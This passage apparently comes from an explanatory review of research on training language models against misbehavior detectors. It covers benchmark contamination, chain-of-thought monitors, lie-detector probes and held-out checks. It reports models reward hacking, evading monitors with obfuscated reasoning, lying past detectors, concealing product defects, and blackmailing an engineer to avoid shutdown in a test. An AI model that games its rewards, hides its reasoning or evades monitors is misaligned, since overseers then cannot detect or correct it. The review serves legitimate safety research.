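### When the test enters the training data

Language models often lack this last protection. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and this text can include public test questions and their answers. Researchers call this *contamination*. Gradient descent then fits the model to the test itself, even if no one intended it.

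*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for contamination in four recent *base models*, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as chatbots. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if it was not in the input and the model reproduced it in full, with the official answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, for example, solved one problem from the programming test HumanEval and then wrote out the next four in order, with their official solutions and a spelling mistake from the original.

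They then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, giving no credit for leaked questions.

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Original average | Average without credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, so contamination, unlike the reuse of ImageNet, can make even the ranking unreliable. But the adjusted scores aren't estimates of ability either. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to under 4%, though it could probably have solved many of those problems without having seen them. The method also misses any question that a model has memorized but doesn't recite.

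A fresh version of a test avoids both problems, but it may also be harder. The benchmark MaxxBench makes small changes to 89 tasks from an existing programming test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original version to 62.5% on the changed one, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop is probably due to score inflation on the original. The scores alone can't show how much because, as with the new ImageNet images, nobody knows how a model unfamiliar with the original would have done on each version. Kimi still scored higher than DeepSeek on the changed tasks.

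Hidden grading rules provide more direct evidence. One task in the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench is to write a harmony in the style of Bach, and hidden tests check that each of the four voices stays within a range not given in the instructions. When the researchers prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. An automatic judge produced these counts, which may include some lucky guesses.

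Developers can't undo contamination, and *M-GATE* (2026), which describes a multilingual benchmark, points out that the risk grows as a test ages. Its test questions are therefore private, which makes its results harder for others to reproduce. Another approach is to keep adding new material. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) tests how well base models predict newly published text, but cautions that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee an uncontaminated test. New text can repeat or paraphrase text already in the training data.

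## Language models trained against misbehavior detectors

A developer who rewards a model for passing a misbehavior detector deliberately makes the detector part of training, whereas benchmark questions usually get into training data by accident. Researchers have reported several such experiments since 2025. Some of the models became more honest, while others kept misbehaving and the detector no longer flagged it.

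### OpenAI's monitor, outside the reward and inside it

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes OpenAI's work, which had two parts that used different models and different versions of the monitor. In the first part, GPT-4o only observed while the researchers trained what was then the company's most advanced reasoning model. Once they knew about the two widespread hacks, they could find instances with a simple text search and check how many the monitor had flagged.

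| What the monitor read | First hack caught | Second hack caught | Both combined | Flags that matched either hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The last column understates the monitors' accuracy, because they were checking for any kind of cheating and some of the other flags were probably correct. The other figures may make the monitors look better than they are, since both hacks were simple and very common. The researchers noticed one hack at the same time as the monitor detected it, and they think they would soon have noticed the other. The monitor also flagged rarer cheats that worked on only one task, but nobody has systematically counted how many of those it missed.

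In the second part, Baker and colleagues made the monitor's verdict part of the reward for a less advanced model. This time the monitor read only the chain of thought. To tempt the model to cheat, they made the tests editable but told it not to edit them. As a held-out measure of cheating, they counted attempts that passed all the tests as the model had left them but failed at least one after the researchers undid its edits. This count is a minimum because it misses other kinds of cheating.

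A comparison model earned its reward just by passing the tests. It cheated more as training went on, and from about halfway through, the monitor caught nearly all of its cheating. The penalized model earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor found no cheating. It cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than the comparison model, but the monitor caught almost none of its remaining cheating.

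The penalized model was the better of the two judged by behavior alone, but its cheating was harder to fix. Frequent, obvious cheating helps a developer find the cause, as it helped OpenAI find the two bugs. A developer with the penalized model would see no sign of cheating and have no reason to look for a cause.

The harm appeared only later in training. To compare training with selection, Baker and colleagues let each model try a task up to 32 times and kept the first attempt that the monitor accepted. Early on, the penalized model produced more genuine solutions than the comparison model and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating among its accepted attempts began to rise quickly, while the comparison model's stayed low. Selection also had a drawback, since by the middle of training the comparison model often used up all 32 attempts without producing one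 that the monitor would accept.

Stopping at the quarter mark would have kept the benefit and avoided the harm. But the researchers could tell when to stop only because they had built a check for cheating into the tasks, and a developer working on ordinary tasks may have no such check.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem in one respect. Baker and colleagues point out that such simple cheats went undetected only because the monitor did not have access to the model's actions, and that more complicated cheating may require reasoning that a monitor can read. They expect this protection to weaken as models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

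Using a monitor only to observe may still influence training slightly. OpenAI fixed the bugs that its monitor found but not the ones it missed, so training could gradually have favored cheats that the monitor didn't recognize. The researchers had no evidence that this had happened.

### Paying for undetected lies

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, tests whether using a lie detector in preference training makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the detector. In *preference training*, a model learns from judgments about which of two answers is better. Cheap reviewers may prefer a convincing lie to the truth, and experts cost too much to check everything. A lie detector could pick out the answers that an expert should see.

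The dataset contains about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a lie. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable material to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. One answer describes the incident and the other denies it. An answer counts as a lie only if the preceding text directly contradicts it.

The detector was a probe on the internal numbers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta. Cundy and Gleave trained the probe on 5% of the conversations and ran it on the rest. They then simulated the reviewers by giving a truthful answer 1 point, an undetected lie 2 points and a detected lie −1. The chance that a reviewer preferred the lie was

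*e*^(points for the lie) / (*e*^(points for the lie) + *e*^(points for the truth)).

This comes to 73% for an undetected lie. For a detected one it comes to 12%, although the paper gives 5%.

These points make an undetected lie the most profitable answer, but they don't make lying profitable in general. Suppose that a model always lies, takes no account of the detector, and gets caught a share *t* of the time. Its average is

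2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*,

which beats the 1 point for honesty only if *t* is below one third. Against a detector that catches 60% of lies, such a model would average 0.2 points. To do better than an honest model, it would have to tell lies that this particular detector tends to miss.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, a second model trained on the reviewers' choices scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), the model learns directly from the existing pairs without writing its own answers.

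| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the labeled data | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the change from honesty to lying was abrupt. Once the detector caught less than about 75% of the lies in the data, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were lies, and nearly all of them got past the detector. Many of those detectors were still good enough to make indiscriminate lying a losing strategy, so the model had adapted to them.

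With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got weaker, and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. With the detector in the table, the reviewers preferred lies about a fifth of the time, which is close to the 15% lying rate that Cundy and Gleave measured. The model seems to have learned the reviewers' overall preference without learning which lies the detector missed. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between DPO and GRPO to exploration, since a model trained with GRPO can try many answers and learn which ones score well. This is plausible, but the two methods also differ in other ways, and DPO is usually the weaker method whatever the behavior being trained.

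GRPO also included a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting point:

return = reward − β × drift.

The drift is a standard measure of how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed, and β is the number of points deducted per unit of drift. Switching from the truth to an undetected lie gains 1 point. At the default β of 0.1, the switch raises the total score only if it adds less than 10 units of drift, but at 0.001 the limit rises to 1,000 units.

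When the detector caught about 68% of lies, this penalty determined the outcome. About 90% of the model's answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the share of lies fell toward zero as β increased. When the detector caught 91% of lies, β made much less difference.

The honesty in that second case may have been fragile. Cundy and Gleave suspect that the scoring model had seen too few undetected lies to learn that they received the most points. When they used a scoring model trained on the exact points instead of the reviewers' choices, the resulting models generally lied more with the same detector. A more capable scoring model might therefore learn this from fewer examples.

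The evaded detector was still useful. In the model that lied 93% of the time, almost all answers scored below the cutoff used in training, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower cutoff would have caught many of the lies but caused more false alarms. Bevan and Hood had similarly expected Harold Shipman to adapt to a known threshold.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors in training only if the detectors catch more than 90% of lies, the penalty for drift is strong, the training method does little exploration (as with DPO), and a separate monitor is kept out of training. They acknowledge that developers of reasoning models increasingly use small values of β, the weight on the drift penalty, so a strong penalty may be hard to use in practice.

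### From one billion parameters to 405 billion

Model size could affect the result in either direction. The internal numbers of larger models separate truth from lies more cleanly, which makes probes more accurate, but larger models may also be better at finding what a probe misses. Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend among three small models. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (weights) and Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion.

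Larger models gave fewer undetected lies after training. With detectors that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of the smallest Llama model's answers after training and 14% of the largest one's. The Qwen models showed the same trend, which was statistically clear in both families for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies and less consistent for weaker detectors.

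Even 14% is high for such a sensitive detector. If it had caught 99% of the trained model's lies, at most 1% of the answers could have been undetected lies. A detector's accuracy before training therefore poorly predicts how much it will miss afterward, even for the largest model in the study.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a version that gave every flagged answer a negative reward without asking an expert, and found no statistically significant increase in deception. But this depends on having few false alarms, because without an expert to correct them, each one gives an honest answer a negative reward.

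False alarms were more common when the detector was trained on a different kind of data. At a setting that caught 90% of lies, a probe trained on the same conversations flagged 0.3% of honest answers for a Llama model and 1.9% for a Qwen model. With probes trained on two other collections of true and false statements, the rates were 3.7% and 14% for Llama, and 43% and 67% for Qwen. These probes missed no more lies than the original, but for every 1,000 honest answers from Qwen, the experts would have had to review at least 430 instead of 19.

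A similar mismatch arose when the researchers trained the probe on other models' answers and then trained a model on its own answers. At sensitive settings, the probe flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers. Training the probe on the model's own answers reduced the problem.

The conversations are also artificial because the text always contains the evidence against the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues admit that a monitor reading the conversation would catch these lies more easily than a probe. They did not study models with a chain of thought. They see reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked answers as the natural next step. FAR.AI has a parallel project on obfuscation, *The Obfuscation Atlas*.

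### Why OpenAI's sensitive monitor still failed

OpenAI's monitor caught almost all of the comparison model's cheating. FAR.AI's results suggest that training against such a sensitive detector should have made OpenAI's model mostly honest, but it didn't. Nobody has varied the differences between the experiments one at a time, but three look important.

OpenAI's monitor read the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could evade the monitor by changing its written reasoning and still cheat. FAR.AI's probe scored the answer that contained the lie, so a model could evade the probe only by changing the answer, possibly to another lie that the probe missed.

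The two detectors were also used at different points in training. OpenAI's monitor judged every new attempt, so each cheat it missed earned a reward immediately and became more likely. FAR.AI used its probe once, to label existing answers, and the trained model then learned from an imperfect copy of those judgments. The probe always read the original model's internal activations, which training could not change.

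The monitor's near-perfect record came from the later part of the comparison run. Earlier in training, when the penalized model was starting to learn, the monitor caught a smaller share of cheating. It may have been less sensitive at the stage that mattered most, which would make OpenAI's result more like FAR.AI's.

### Google's accidental penalty

A penalty on written reasoning can also get into training by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought. The run did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for the run in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

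During training, features that usually indicate reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall was in hacking-related words, and the number of hacks that the model mentioned probably fell by much less. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 mentioned. A 26% increase would bring the total to 126, with about 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, and mentioned ones would have fallen by only about a tenth. A developer who counted hacking-related words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, although it had grown by a quarter.

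Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. Hacking-related language stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The comparison is weaker evidence about why hacking itself increased. OpenAI's comparison model also cheated more as training went on, with no penalty on its reasoning, so Google's model might have done the same without the penalty.

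The run adds to OpenAI's result because nobody designed it to produce obfuscated misbehavior. But it is only one small run, and the shift was much milder than OpenAI's, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Repairing a model after training

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to undo this kind of damage. They first produced it on purpose by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to pass visible tests on short programming tasks while getting its chain of thought past a monitor. They used hidden tests to identify the programs that really worked. In the version of the model they chose to repair, 86.3% of attempts were hacks, and the monitor caught 1.4% of them.

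Other researchers had rewarded models directly for making a monitor's judgments accurate, with limited and inconsistent gains. Anwar and colleagues left the monitor out of the repair, so that training gave the model no particular monitor to evade. They rewarded a chain of thought for making the program that followed it easier to predict. The model writes several chains of thought for each task, and the reward for one of them is

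(1 / program length) × [log *P*(program given its own chain of thought) − log(average *P*(program given each chain of thought))].

Suppose there are four chains of thought, and a program has a probability of 0.4 after its own chain of thought and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three. The average is 0.15, so the part in square brackets is log(0.4/0.15), or about 0.98. If the reasoning did not affect the program, all four probabilities would be equal and the reward would be zero.

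The training concentrated on the least informative chains of thought. A constraint also discouraged the model from changing which programs followed a given chain of thought. Without this constraint, the model could have earned the reward by attaching private meanings to ordinary words, which would not help a human reader or another monitor.

| Version of the model | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks the monitor caught | False alarms |
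|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After repair | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After repair without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After a reward for longer reasoning only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

In 100 attempts, the number of hacks the monitor missed fell from about 85 to 17. Longer reasoning does not explain the drop, because the version in the last row wrote chains of thought of about the same average length and improved much less. The version without the constraint hacked least, but it wrote fewer than half as many correct programs as the fully repaired model, and the monitor flagged a fifth of its honest attempts.

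Most of the improvement came from the model hacking less, not from it hacking more openly. Anwar and colleagues had one version of the model write programs from another version's reasoning, and found that the damaged model could already write correct code when given the right reasoning. The repair made it produce such reasoning more often. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks.

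The method worked better on a model whose reasoning had become less informative without any penalty from a monitor. Anwar and colleagues followed a recipe by Haskins and colleagues (2026) to train the larger open model GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents. The documents taught the model to conceal product defects from customers, and said the model would be shut down if a monitor detected the concealment. The model then denied defects in 55.6% of the conversations about defective products, and a monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. After repair, the model denied defects in 24.5% of such conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

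This second case also shows that keeping a detector out of the reward doesn't fully protect it, since reading about a monitor was enough to change the model's reasoning. The repair might also help in this case, because it needs neither a monitor nor examples of misbehavior. In an earlier paper, Anwar and others used the same kind of reward alongside a monitor's penalty, to keep the reasoning informative while the penalty applied. It is still unclear how well the gains would last through further training or a deliberate attempt to evade the monitor.

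## Detectors kept out of training

A developer can keep a detector out of the reward and run it only on the finished model, but then has to decide what to do if the model fails. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), Matt MacDermott proposes discarding the model and training a new one by a different method. MacDermott considers a pause in AI development implausible and training against the detector doomed.

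### Rejecting a model and starting again

MacDermott argues from an invented example in which a developer has a list of ideas for training an *aligned* model, one that behaves as people intend, but only 10% of the ideas work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The test is also easy to evade, because a small change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

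Suppose the developer picks ideas at random, tests each finished model and discards the failures. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of these would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. In general,

odds after passing = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass).

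The odds that a model is aligned start at 1 to 9, and passing the test multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which makes them even. Since 18% of models pass, the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes.

If the developer instead penalizes models during training for failing the test, gradient descent will probably find the small change that lets a misaligned model pass. Nearly all 1,000 models then pass, but still only 100 are aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. MacDermott presents this result as likely rather than proven, because it depends on the path gradient descent takes. Training against a detector can turn out better, as it did when Cundy and Gleave used very sensitive lie detectors.

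Suppose Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and both test people by asking them to translate the same sentence. Alice asks passers-by without warning, so the first person who succeeds probably does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, so anyone can look up the translation before reaching him, and his winner is no more likely to speak French than any other passer-by.

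Selection helps much less if aligned models are rare and the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models pass the test twice as often as misaligned ones, a pass raises the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2%. MacDermott accepts that the outlook would then be bleak, but adds that several decent, independent detectors could together match one very good detector. Passing seven independent tests of this quality, for example, would multiply the odds by 128 and raise the chance of alignment from 1% to 56%.

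### Ideas that fail together

The 50% figure assumes that the training ideas succeed or fail independently. A reader objected that their outcomes are probably correlated, because alignment may be easy enough for many of the ideas to work or so hard that almost none do.

In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. If none works, a developer who keeps trying until a model passes will reject about nine misaligned models on average, then accept one that the test misses. The developer will therefore end up with an aligned model only 10% of the time, the same as without the test.

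The number of failures before the first pass still provides useful information.

| First model to pass | Chance that it is aligned |
|---|---|
| The first one trained | 50% |
| The second | 10% |
| The third | 1.2% |

In this extreme case, a model that passes after two others have failed has a 1.2% chance of being aligned, the same as a first model that fails. MacDermott agreed that selection helps only if some ideas work and others don't, but doubted that every idea would work even if alignment were easy.

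Developers also base their next idea on earlier models that scored well, rather than choosing at random, and they usually aim for the highest score instead of stopping at the first model that passes. This makes selection somewhat more like training. MacDermott acknowledges this, but argues that selection still does much less damage than gradient descent, which fits researchers' experience of reusing ordinary benchmarks for years.

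Another reader argued that the ordinary training objective may already be correlated with the test. If so, training could affect the test's results even though the developer never used them as a reward. MacDermott's example leaves this out because it assumes the test is equally accurate for every model on the list.

### Identical scores, different behavior

*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, proposes that developers make it a top priority to build and test safeguards that let them catch and fix misalignment in models they have trained or released. Developers would also need a way to tell whether a fix has worked, and the detector used to make the fix may not provide one.

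Zhou and Tao demonstrated this in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and short programming tasks. The model earned its reward by passing one visible test. The researchers also checked its programs with hidden tests, and counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. The monitor measured how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final answer, because hacks in these tasks tended to involve an early decision. A high monitor score reduced the reward.

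Zhou and Tao tried two versions of this penalty and trained three models with each, changing only the random numbers used in training.

| Version of the penalty | Median monitor score in each run | Hacks in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Checks five points in the reasoning | 0, 0, 0 | 15.6%, 88.3%, 93.8% |
| Checks one early point | 0, 0, 0 | 9.4%, 13.3%, 93.0% |

A developer with only the monitor's median score could not have told the model that hacked 9.4% of the time from the one that hacked 93.8%. The average scores didn't help either. With the one-point version, the run with by far the most hacking had the lowest average.

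A low score can also come from a mistake in how the developer uses the detector. Zhou and Tao trained three more models against a probe that had done reasonably well before training, when they applied it at the end of the model's code. During training, they applied it later in the text, where its score was almost zero from the first recorded step. The penalty therefore had little effect, and at least 95% of the answers in every run were hacks.

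The hidden tests worked as a held-out measure because they ran the programs, so the model's explanations of them couldn't affect the results. Developers can't check most of a model's work this way, so they often have to use another monitor or probe as the held-out measure.

### Evasion and degradation

In 2026, Aether Research, an AI safety organization, tested whether monitors and probes stay reliable when developers keep them out of training. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming tasks where it could pass the visible test with a simple hack. The reward was

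reward = 1 if the program passes the visible test, otherwise 0, minus λ × suspicion.

Here suspicion is a detector's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In most of the runs, λ was 1, so a successful hack with a suspicion score of 0.95 received a reward of 0.05, while one with a score of 0.45 received 0.55. Even in runs where the model stayed honest, it solved at most about 60% of the tasks, so it could still gain reward by hacking the rest.

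The researchers used six detectors, of which four were monitors and two were probes. The monitors were based on two language models, one weaker and one stronger, each in a version that read only the trained model's answer and a version that also read its chain of thought. In each run, the researchers either trained the model against one detector and used the others only to observe, or trained it with no detector in the reward.

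They distinguished two ways a detector can get worse. A model *evades* a detector if its hacks get lower suspicion scores than before. A detector *degrades* if it becomes worse at separating hacks from honest work. An invented example with scores from 0 to 10 and a standard deviation of 1 shows why the difference matters.

| | Average score for hacks | Average score for honest answers | Hacks above a cutoff of 7 | Honest answers above a cutoff of 7 |
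|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 | 5 | 98% | 2% |
| Evaded but not degraded | 5 | 1 | 2% | Almost none |
| Degraded but not evaded | 9 | 8 | 98% | 84% |

The evaded detector looks useless at the old cutoff, but changing the cutoff to 3 would restore its original accuracy. No cutoff would restore the degraded detector's accuracy, because its two sets of scores now overlap.

To measure degradation, Aether's researchers divided the gap between the two averages by the standard deviation. This gives 4 for the first two rows and 1 for the last. They also reported the *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

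In one run, the researchers trained the model against the weaker monitor that read the chain of thought. They didn't use the stronger monitor with the same information in the reward, but its AUROC still fell from 0.996 to 0.810. Before training, it scored an honest answer above a hack in about one pair in 250, and afterward it did so in almost one in five. Hacks still received high scores, but honest answers scored higher than before. A developer using the old cutoff would probably have caught most of the hacks but also had many more false alarms.

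In that run, the weaker monitors and the probes could no longer separate hacks from honest work. The weaker monitors gave hacks scores near zero, and the probes came to give high scores to almost everything.

The results were better when the researchers trained against a strong monitor. The model rarely evaded it, and most of the other detectors seemed to get better at separating hacks from honest work. Training against a probe, by contrast, made all the language-model monitors noticeably less accurate. It may have harmed them even more than it harmed the other probe, but that comparison is very uncertain.

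Most detectors also became slightly less accurate when the reward included no detector. The researchers suspect this happened because the model hacked more as training went on, so its answers differed more from the ones they had first tested the detectors on. A detector's accuracy before training may therefore not hold afterward, even if the detector is kept out of the reward.

These results come from a few dozen runs with one small model and one set of tasks. The averages include only runs in which the model hacked more than 10% of the time at some point, and it seldom did so against a strong monitor unless the penalty was very low. The researchers put little confidence in the figure for any particular pair of detectors, and said they could not have predicted whether training against a monitor would harm a probe, or the reverse. A developer would therefore need to test each combination instead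 of assuming that two detectors are independent because they work differently.

The strong monitor's success may not last with more capable models. In the few cases where the strong monitors gave hacks slightly lower suspicion scores, the weaker monitors' scores fell at least as much. A model that learned to evade the strongest detector might therefore evade the rest. But this is an extrapolation, since many of those hacks still had scores of about 0.9.

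Held-out detectors seemed more prone to evasion than to degradation, which suggests that developers should set new cutoffs after training. To do so, they need a reliable way to label at least a sample of answers as hacks or honest work. Checking the held-out detectors several times during training would also help, because the detectors tended to get worse gradually. But if developers change the training whenever a score looks bad, they are using the detectors they meant to keep out to select how the model is trained.

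### Looking in more than one place

A held-out measure can also miss a problem because it covers the wrong situations. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, describe a set of 13 evaluations that OpenAI built to find out how well a monitor can predict what a model does. In one of them, a model gets programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly, so any program that passes the tests must have cheated. The researchers then check whether the monitor noticed. For most of the evaluations, they score the result as

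true positive rate × true negative rate,

where the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. One that flags everything scores zero.

To test the evaluations, the researchers damaged two models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, and its overall score dropped sharply. They penalized the other for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking. Its overall score did not fall, and only the evaluation with impossible programming tasks showed a small decline. A developer using only one of the other 12 evaluations would have missed the damage.

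The targeted penalty may have had so little effect because the three topics rarely came up in training. Guan and colleagues ran only a few such experiments and make no strong claims about them. They also found some reassuring evidence about ordinary training, in which OpenAI does not directly reward or penalize what the chain of thought contains. During reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the average score rose early and then mostly held steady, apart from a notable dip midway through the second run.

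OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same work, points out that models may misbehave less often in tests as alignment improves, leaving fewer cases for checking a monitor. Some of the 13 evaluations therefore test monitors on harmless behavior, such as which theorem a model used to solve a problem. It is unclear how well these results predict whether a monitor would catch real misbehavior.

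### When detectors share blind spots

Using several detectors helps most if they miss different things. In MacDermott's example, adding a second test as good as the first would raise the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 90% if the two tests' mistakes were independent. Of the original 1,000 models, 81 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass both tests. If the second test made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance would stay at 50%. If it passed 40% of the misaligned models that the first one missed, 81 aligned and 36 misaligned models would pass both, and the chance would be 69%.

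Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions. In a collection of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. In a collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

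This affects models that judge other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, and warns that people may rely more on AI oversight just as its failures become more correlated.

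Choosing a different type of judge may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of judge, called a decision model, and found that they made many of the same mistakes. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that looking for contradictions among judges' answers won't reveal a consistent mistake they share.

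None of these comparisons involved training a model against a judge, so they address a different kind of independence from the one in Aether's experiment. Two detectors might miss different hacks at first, but training against one could still make the other less accurate. Or they might miss the same hacks even before any training. A developer using one detector in training and another as a check has to consider both possibilities.

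### Training on situations like the test

Developers can also weaken a test without using its scores in training, by training a model on situations that closely resemble it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their test put Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They also used a separate automated audit to look for misbehavior in a wider range of situations.

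They first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which it did nothing unethical. They then tried responses that also explained the model's values, and finally a quite different set of conversations in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the model for advice. The table gives each dataset's size in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.

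| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, ethical choice only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model's reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% or less |

Models trained on the last two datasets did about equally well on the test. On the audit, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. A developer who looked only at the test would have had no reason to prefer the advice data, except that it was 28 times smaller.

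Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on data resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone on the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained without the test-like data.

The content of the advice mattered as well as the situation. Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Without this step, the model misbehaved on the test 19% of the time, hardly less than with no added data.

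In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not target blackmail. With a smaller model, they found that the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to discourage harmful behavior. This held both on the test and on a shorter version of the audit. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack if its training tasks rewarded hacking.

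The test was not completely held out even for the advice data, because the researchers used it to compare many versions of their datasets. The audit is therefore better evidence that the advice data improved Claude's behavior more generally. The researchers caution that neither the test nor the audit can rule out misbehavior in situations it doesn't cover.

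## What carries over to misbehavior detectors and where the comparison fails

Teachers, attackers and training runs can all raise a score without improving what it is meant to measure, but they differ in what they change and what information they use.

| | Schools | Image defenses | Misbehavior detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what optimizes | Teachers and administrators | An attacker with a computer | Gradient descent, and the developer who decides which models to keep |
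| What changes | Teaching, and sometimes the answer sheets | One input at a time | The model's weights |
| What the optimizer can see | Old tests, official standards and published scores | In the strictest tests, the whole defense, including its weights | Usually one score per attempt, sometimes the detector's gradient |
| Independent check | A low-stakes audit test | The correct label of each image | Hidden tests for some programming tasks, and often nothing for motives |

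An attacker who alters a picture leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas training against a detector changes the model's weights. Those weights affect everything the model does afterward, so evasion learned in training can spread to tasks where no detector was running, just as good habits spread when Anthropic trained Claude on advice to people facing dilemmas.

Training usually uses less information than an attacker who can read every weight. In Zhou and Tao's runs with a probe, it used more than usual because the penalty also passed the probe's gradient back into the model. Teachers have more information than training usually uses but less than such an attacker, since they can study old tests but not next year's.

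### Two meanings of "obfuscated"

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used "obfuscated" for gradients that the designer of a defense had hidden from the attacker. In later work on language models, the word describes misbehavior that a trained model hides from a detector. Here the detector is the defense and the model is the attacker, so the attacker is now the one hiding something.

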